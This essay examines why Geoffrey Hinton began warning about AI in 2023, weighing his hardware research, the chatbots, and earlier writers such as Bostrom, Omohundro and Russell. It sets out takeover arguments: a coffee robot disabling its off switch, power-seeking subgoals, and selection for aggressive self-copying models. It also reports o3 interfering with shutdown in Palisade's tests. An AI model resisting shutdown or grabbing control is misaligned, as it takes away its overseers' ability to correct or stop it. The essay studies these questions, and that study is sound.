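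Hinton had already shortened his timeline when CBS interviewed him, before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, although CBS did not broadcast the interview until 25 March. He could have used an early version without knowing it, since Microsoft revealed on 14 March that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4. GPT-4 probably affected how strongly he felt by May, when he told the MIT Technology Review conference that its performance was one of the things that had changed his mind.

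GPT-4 also removed one of Hinton's remaining reasons for thinking that brains learned better than neural networks. Researchers had long pointed out that networks need far more examples than people do. According to Hamilton, Hinton argued that this was no longer true once a model had finished its main training, because GPT-4 could then pick up new things very quickly. Hamilton compares this to a trained physicist absorbing a new finding faster than a school student. The comparison slightly overstates the model's ability, because it normally forgets the new thing when the conversation ends.

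In *T for Transformer*, a May 2023 post for the London Review of Books, Taylor suggests another influence. Programmers had begun connecting language models to the internet as agents, with names like BabyAGI, that create and pursue their own goals. Taylor thought the mere idea of these agents might make someone who had spent a lifetime on neural networks wonder whether that had been right. The agents appeared too late to explain why Hinton's timeline had changed by 1 March, but they could have added to his worry in April.

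### A reversed assumption about brains

A TIME profile from September 2023 gives the explanation that best fits the dates. Hinton had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. During February he had a "slow eureka moment" in which he realised that the digital intelligence people already had might be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big".

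His statements in 2022 confirm that he held the earlier belief. On *Theory and Practice*, he said the missing ingredient in AI was a feature of the brain that existing computers could not use. At NeurIPS, he promoted an algorithm that he hoped would bring him closer to how the brain works.

As long as he believed this, the facts about hardware did not seem alarming. Exact copying made computers convenient, and the need for each mortal machine to learn separately was a nuisance. He saw backpropagation's dependence on digital hardware as a flaw that a better algorithm would one day fix. Once he considered that digital machines might already have the better design, the same facts counted in their favour, and people were in the position of the billion toddlers.

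The old belief also explains Hinton's old timeline. If machines could overtake people only by becoming more like brains, somebody first had to discover how brains learn. Hinton had been trying for fifty years, so he had good reason to expect a long wait. The wait was much shorter if digital networks only needed to be bigger. TIME calculated that models could have 100 trillion connections, about as many as a brain, in less than five years. Similar reasoning may be why Hinton's new range started at five years.

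This explains which belief changed, but not why. The failed search for an analog procedure and the success of the chatbots would each have been easier to dismiss without the other. If his analog research had gone well, Hinton could have seen ChatGPT as an impressive step toward something more like a brain. If the chatbots had been poor, he could have kept assuming that the brain had a secret he hadn't found. Together, the failure and the success suggested that the method he found unsatisfying was better. This is a reconstruction, since he has not explained it in exactly those terms, but it accounts for the delay better than any one cause alone.

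### How his accounts have shifted

In all of Hinton's accounts, the change was recent and fairly quick, and involved comparing digital models with the brain. The accounts differ on the date. Metz's article places it in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems that used much more data. TIME places it in February 2023, and on The Diary of a CEO Hinton spoke of "a eureka month or two". These can all be right if he gradually grew more impressed with language models in 2022 and drew the general conclusion early the next year.

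The accounts also differ in how much weight they give the analog research. In the press coverage of May 2023, the main evidence is what language models could do. Smithsonian Magazine, for example, attributes the change to the progress of AI over the previous five years. By August, Hinton was using the contrast between analog and digital computing in his Wired interview to suggest a safer kind of machine. Rothman includes both causes in his November profile without saying which came first. He describes Hinton's growing unease with ChatGPT near the beginning and the work on mortal chips much later, where he writes that Hinton had come to think, "regretfully", that digital intelligence might be more powerful. In the 2024 lecture and the 2025 podcast, the account begins with the analog research. An undated quotation on the nbaradar page gives that research as the only cause.

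The Cambridge lecture is strong evidence against the idea that Hinton has gradually rewritten his story around his own research. He built the whole lecture on the analog comparison less than four weeks after he left Google. Much of the apparent shift in his story may come from who was asking and how much time he had. A newspaper reporter with limited space was more likely to print a remark about ChatGPT than an explanation of voltages.

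Broadcasters and universities have continued to emphasise the chatbots. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023), about Hinton's 60 Minutes interview that October, links his decision to speak out to the rapid development of ChatGPT and PaLM. The university's *The Godfather in Conversation* combines the two explanations, saying that the kind of digital intelligence behind those models may have an unexpected advantage.

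### How far to trust his memory

Hinton told Rothman that people make up the past more than they retrieve it, and that telling the truth is "just making it up correctly". His example was John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified about White House conversations before he knew they had been taped. Dean got details wrong and confused who had said what, but Hinton thought the gist of his testimony was right.

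In 1981, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts and found much the same. He also found that Dean tended to remember himself as more central to events than he was. A scientist who remembers his own research as the cause of an important realisation could be making a similar mistake.

People can also be wrong about their reasons even when their memory is fresh. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them. Hinton's statements from May 2023 are better evidence than those from 2025 of what he believed and when, but only slightly better evidence of what led him to believe it.

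The record supports the outline of Hinton's account. He was working on analog hardware beforehand, he had described the joke test before PaLM, and his timeline shortened between December 2022 and March 2023, or at least he first announced the shorter timeline then. But the analog work and the release of ChatGPT fall in the same few months, so the dates don't show how much each influenced him.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also became publicly alarmed in early 2023, and he dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT appeared. Bengio had helped to invent equilibrium propagation, a learning method suited to analog hardware, but he does not give that work as a reason. His case suggests that the chatbots alone could have alarmed someone with Hinton's background, although LeCun saw the same chatbots and told Rothman that he was not scared of AI.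 Hinton's research may have made him more willing to take the chatbots seriously, but he could well have reached a similar view without it.

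## The argument for danger and the role of outside writing

Hinton's argument about hardware concludes that digital systems will become more intelligent than people, which is not by itself a reason to fear them. Nicholas Thompson raised this in May 2024, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). After Hinton described his analog research, Thompson asked why the discovery had brought so much fear as well as excitement. Hinton answered that it had made him think the machines would overtake people sooner than he had expected, and that they were "just a better form of intelligence".

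Both halves of that answer are about intelligence, and an optimist could accept them. Later in the interview, Hinton said he would love to have a family doctor who had seen a hundred million patients and could remember them all. Such a doctor is possible only because digital systems can pool what they learn, so one of Hinton's main hopes depends on the same advantage that frightens him. He needs further premises to show that the machines would be dangerous, about what they would try to do and whether people could stop them.

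### Agents that set their own subgoals

In the profile that Scanlan annotated, Hinton told Rothman that an effective system must be able to create its own subgoals. A subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, an AI booking a holiday has to settle the dates before it can reserve a room, and its owner doesn't want to spell out every step.

Few people dispute this premise, since companies already sell agents that work for hours on programming tasks and choose most of the intermediate steps themselves. But the danger comes mainly from agents with open-ended goals, because an agent that stops once it has booked a holiday has little use for lasting power. It is unclear whether current systems have open-ended goals. Hinton agreed with the New Statesman in 2023 that the motives of existing AIs, if they have any, are unknown.

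### Control as a subgoal

Some subgoals help with almost any goal. In October 2023 remarks quoted in CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023), Hinton called getting more power a "very obvious" subgoal for anyone who wants to get anything done. He told Rothman that control doesn't have to be physical, citing Donald Trump, who could invade the Capitol "with words".

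Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simple version of the argument in a Facebook discussion with Yann LeCun and others in October 2019. With numbers added, suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, which has a value of 1, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The expected value is 0.99 if the robot leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that simply maximises expected value will disable the switch, however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no fear of it.

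LeCun replied that designers would build safeguards into the robot's objective. A penalty of 0.02 for tampering with the switch would reduce the value of doing so to 0.98, so the robot would leave it alone. But locking the kitchen door would keep people away from the switch just as well, and it carries no penalty. LeCun and Russell disagree largely about whether designers can anticipate all such workarounds.

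LeCun also told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. He may be right about its source, but the coffee robot doesn't have that desire. Rothman makes a similar point about ant colonies, which kill competitors in vast numbers without "wanting" anything.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of three. An agent whose favourite among the four outcomes is random will prefer the second door three times out of four. However, developers do not pick goals at random, and trained networks do not always find the best way to achieve them. Turner later objected to people using his theorems as evidence about trained systems.

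Experiments with real models are more informative. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared if the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths.

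The model therefore seems to have been trying to finish its work rather than save itself, which is the kind of behaviour Hinton's premise predicts. But one clear sentence was enough to stop it. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough for a much more capable system with a much bigger task.

### Control by less intelligent beings

In a May 2023 interview quoted in KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*, Hinton said that there are "very few examples of more intelligent things controlled by less intelligent things". By October he had put it more strongly, saying in a remark quoted by CP24, "If things much more intelligent than us want to get control, they will."

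Less intelligent people have often controlled more intelligent ones. Generals controlled the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who included Hinton's cousin Joan, and company directors routinely control engineers who are cleverer than they are. Hinton could fairly reply that these differences in intelligence are small and that the people in charge had laws and police behind them. The difference between people and chimpanzees is closer to the one he fears.

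But comparisons between species have a different weakness. Chimpanzees did not design people, and evolution gave each species its own interests long before they met, whereas people choose the training that gives an AI its goals, even if they don't fully control the result. Hinton's usual exception to the premise about intelligence and control is a baby, who controls its mother because evolution has shaped what she wants. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. If that worked, the premise would still be true in general, but it would no longer be a reason to expect disaster.

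### What machines would do with control

Hinton's argument also depends on machines using their control in ways that are bad for people, an assumption he often leaves unstated. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* describes how the philosopher Jennifer Nagel questioned this assumption at a University of Toronto event in 2023. She wondered whether the best AIs might take our side because they found us interesting. She pointed out that she could be interesting to talk to without being smarter than the other person, as long as she knew something they didn't.

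This is a reasonable hope, but interest gives only limited protection. People find gorillas fascinating, yet both species are critically endangered, mostly because people wanted land, meat and minerals. Nagel's suggestion also allows for a future in which machines look after people well but people have no say in it.

Hinton also argues for the same conclusion from competition. In the account in Noema, the systems that grab the most resources become the smartest, so competition rewards those that are aggressive and protect themselves. This is the only place where the hardware argument directly supports the argument for danger, because natural selection needs things that reproduce, and digital models, unlike analog ones, can be copied exactly. Selection also needs the copies to vary, which further training could provide. At present, companies decide which models to copy, and they mostly choose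 the ones that customers like. Selection for aggression would become a serious worry once models could copy themselves, but by then people would already have lost some control.

Hinton does not treat these premises as certain. According to Digital Watch's summary of his later conversation with Thompson, he puts the chance of catastrophe within twenty years at 20 per cent. He has elsewhere put the chance that AI will surpass people in that time at about 50 per cent. If only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, his figures imply a 40 per cent chance that its arrival would be catastrophic. Both estimates are guesses, made on different occasions, but they suggest he thinks the hardware argument could be right and the outcome still be fine.

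Other critics have objected to the attention the danger gets, a complaint about priorities that does not address Hinton's premises. On the day of Hinton's October 2023 remarks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, wrote that stoking existential fear had "served as a distraction". An editorial in the journal Nature had made the same complaint in June. Hinton answered, in the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, that the risk was real and that people needed to work out in advance how to deal with it.

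### Earlier statements of the premises

All of the premises predate 2023. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, traces the worry to the first computer scientists. In 1951 Alan Turing argued that computers would probably exceed the intellect of their inventors, and people should therefore expect machines to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a very intelligent machine would design still better ones. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

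Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the argument about subgoals explicit in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He considered a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions would help it play more chess. Hinton's "get more control" is a shorter version of the same idea.

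Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI development, but it later turned to studying the risks. In a 2008 book chapter, he supplied the premise that Hinton tends to leave out, arguing that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because their atoms would be useful for something else. Bostrom named the general principle "instrumental convergence" in 2012 and developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) repeated the coffee example and introduced the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to let people switch them off.

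Even the hardware argument has a precedent in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which lists several advantages that digital minds would have over brains, including that they would be easy to copy. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI synchronising their databases, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Hinton told his MIT Technology Review audience almost the same thing nine years later.

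### Influence or independent discovery

Similar arguments can arise independently. Turing and Omohundro reached much the same worry more than fifty years apart, and Hinton calls the subgoal of power obvious. To use invented figures, suppose Hinton would have had a 90 per cent chance of using this argument if he had absorbed it from earlier writers, and a 60 per cent chance if he had to think of it himself. For someone who started out undecided between the two, his use of the argument would raise the chance of influence from 50 to only 60 per cent.

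Distinctive shared vocabulary could suggest that Hinton drew on Bostrom or Omohundro, much as a shared odd mistake suggests that one manuscript was copied from another, since two writers are unlikely to make it independently. Hinton's word "subgoal" is not good evidence of this, because AI researchers had used it since the 1950s and Hinton took his doctorate among people who wrote programs that planned by breaking goals into subgoals. "Existential threat" is better evidence, since Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, according to The New Yorker. But by 2023 the phrase was common in newspapers, so Hinton could have picked it up without reading Bostrom.

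Hinton's account of how copies of an AI pool what they learn is closer to Bostrom's, but it is also clearer how Hinton arrived at it himself. Bostrom's copies swap databases, while Hinton's average their gradients, which engineers at Google did every day, so he didn't need to get the idea from Bostrom. But Bostrom had seen earlier that this engineering convenience might be a reason to worry.

### Hinton and Bostrom in 2015

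Hinton met Bostrom in 2015 at a Royal Society conference in London, where Hinton was the keynote speaker. Khatchadourian found them talking as the conference wound down. Hinton was giving his forecast of 2070 at the earliest, and added that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

This may have been a reference to a remark Bostrom had made earlier that day. When an attendee objected that people would not be able to contain AI, Bostrom answered that people tend to fall into two camps, those who think the problem is probably hopeless and those who think it will solve itself. If Hinton had heard that exchange, he was putting himself in the first camp. But when Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton talked about governments. He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already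 trying to abuse similar technology.

Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing the research, then. He said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He gave reporters the same premise about intelligence and control in 2023, and in 2025 he built on the exception of the baby and its mother.

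In 2015, Hinton already believed that people would probably be unable to control a more intelligent machine, but he did not expect one in his lifetime and saw the misuse of AI by governments as a nearer problem. He could therefore state an important part of the argument for danger eight years before it alarmed him. The exchange doesn't show that he learned the premise from Bostrom, who had avoided talking about existential risk in his lecture that day.

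### Other evidence of contact

In 2023, Hinton told Lazarus that there was now "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity. He admitted that he had ignored the threat before, which implies that he had already heard of it.

Hinton could hardly have avoided hearing the idea that AI might be dangerous. Khatchadourian describes a field that had discussed it for years, although Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* claims that few AI experts paid it serious attention before Hinton spoke out. In 2009 leading researchers met at Asilomar in California to consider long-term risks. Most were sceptical, and Bart Selman, one of the organisers, summed up the mood as "it's all academic". After another meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015, many prominent researchers signed a letter calling for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Hinton was working at Google when it bought the British company DeepMind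 in 2014, and DeepMind made an ethics board a condition of the sale. In 2015 his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe.

Hinton's contacts with people concerned about AI risk are easy to find from the spring of 2023 onward. CSER, which was founded to study existential risks, hosted his Cambridge lecture that May. A few days later, he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By October he had written a paper on extreme risks with Bengio, Russell and others. In later interviews, he has named Yudkowsky as an example of someone who is nearly certain of disaster.

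All of this came after Hinton changed his mind, and he could know what Yudkowsky concludes without having read him. Hinton's public explanations rarely cite a book or paper on AI risk. The New Statesman says he trusts his intuition, a habit he learned over the decades when people ignored his ideas. "My intuition is: we're toast," he said. Someone who thinks this way may absorb an argument from conversation and later remember only the conclusion.

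### Roger Grosse

The clearest evidence of outside influence on Hinton in 2023 points to conversations rather than writing. Hinton told Thompson that he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of the year. Around March he began talking to others who were scared of it, such as Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, and they encouraged him to go public. He then decided to leave Google so he could speak freely.

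An unsigned summary of one of Hinton's talks gives a stronger version of this story, in which Grosse convinced him that the risk from superintelligent AI was serious. The summary is a list of short points and does not quote Hinton, so his own account to Thompson is better evidence. He told Thompson that he was already worried when he spoke to Grosse. Both accounts could be true if Hinton was worried about the threat in January but not sure until March that it deserved a public warning.

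Grosse also connects Hinton with the earlier literature. In August 2023 Grosse was the lead author of a study of language models from Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and employed many people who took Bostrom's concerns seriously. Hinton could therefore have learned arguments that began with Omohundro or Bostrom from a colleague in his department.

At the Toronto event where Nagel spoke, Hinton advised students to "Work on AI safety," the Schwartz Reisman Institute reports. He named Sutskever, Grosse and David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, as researchers on the subject. Local examples made sense for a Toronto audience, but these were also fellow specialists, and Hinton was probably more inclined to listen to them than to a philosopher who had never trained a neural network.

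### Three versions of the historical claim

Outside writing could have affected Hinton in different ways, and each would have left different traces.

| Version | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Outside writing played no part | No sign that Hinton knew the argument before 2023, and little contact with people who had studied it |
| It supplied arguments but not the trigger | Years of knowing about the argument without alarm, then a change that follows technical events |
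| It prepared him earlier than he says | Signs of growing concern between 2015 and 2022, before the chatbots and the failed analog work |

Outside writing probably played some part in Hinton's argument for danger. He had met Bostrom, had known about the threat but ignored it, and talked to worried colleagues before he went public. He may have worked out every premise himself, but people around him were discussing the same ones.

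The 2015 exchange offers some support for the view that he was prepared earlier than he says, as does the speed with which his alarm developed. Within a few months of deciding that digital intelligence might be better than the brain, he was talking about human extinction. His long-held belief that people could not control a smarter machine would have made that step easier. But if so, his interviews between 2015 and 2022 should show growing concern, and those described earlier show very little.

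Outside writing probably gave Hinton some of his arguments but did not prompt his change of view in early 2023. He had known of the danger for at least eight years but saw it as a problem for the distant future. In early 2023 he revised his estimate of how soon it would matter, which he attributes to his hardware research and to language models. He could easily have thought of the premise about control himself. Outside writing is a more likely source for the broader idea that losing control could mean extinction, which he had previously left to other people.

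### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio's exposure to the argument is better documented. He took part in the 2019 Facebook discussion in which Russell described the coffee robot, and he asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point. Bengio therefore knew the argument about control more than three years before he publicly expressed alarm. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he asked why he had not taken the danger seriously sooner, and suggested that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could be harmful.

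Hinton and Bengio both knew of the danger but set it aside as remote, and took it up when they no longer thought it was. LeCun took part in the same Facebook discussion and saw the same chatbots, but was not alarmed. Neither the argument nor the chatbots were enough on their own to persuade an expert who rejected the argument's premises.

However, the three are friends who had worked together for decades, so they are not independent cases. Hinton and Bengio could have influenced each other in early 2023, and Hinton told Thompson that their views of the danger are very similar.

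### If the earlier literature had not existed

If Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had never written about the dangers of AI, Hinton would probably still have concluded that digital intelligence was better than the brain's, because he drew that conclusion from his own field. He would probably also have thought of the problem of control, because it takes only a few steps of reasoning, Turing had already raised it, and Hinton's comparison with parents and children sounds like his own.

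In the spring of 2023, Hinton found colleagues who were already frightened, a research centre on existential risk that wanted him to lecture, and reporters who knew what that term meant. Without them, he would have been less likely to act as he did. He might have given a few gloomy interviews about Putin and autonomous weapons, retired at 75 as he had planned, and been slower to speak of extinction.

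The literature may also have influenced the events that alarmed him. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015, several months before he helped found OpenAI. Without these writers, there might have been no OpenAI and no ChatGPT in November 2022. Google would probably still have built PaLM, but it was keeping such systems private, and the public race that worried Hinton might have started later. Since both the chatbots and the warnings about them might have been different without the literature, it is impossible to say with any confidence what Hinton would have believed by May 2023.

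The narrower question of what Hinton had read and heard by the time he changed his mind is easier to answer. His emails from January to March 2023 or a detailed account from Grosse of their discussions might show this.
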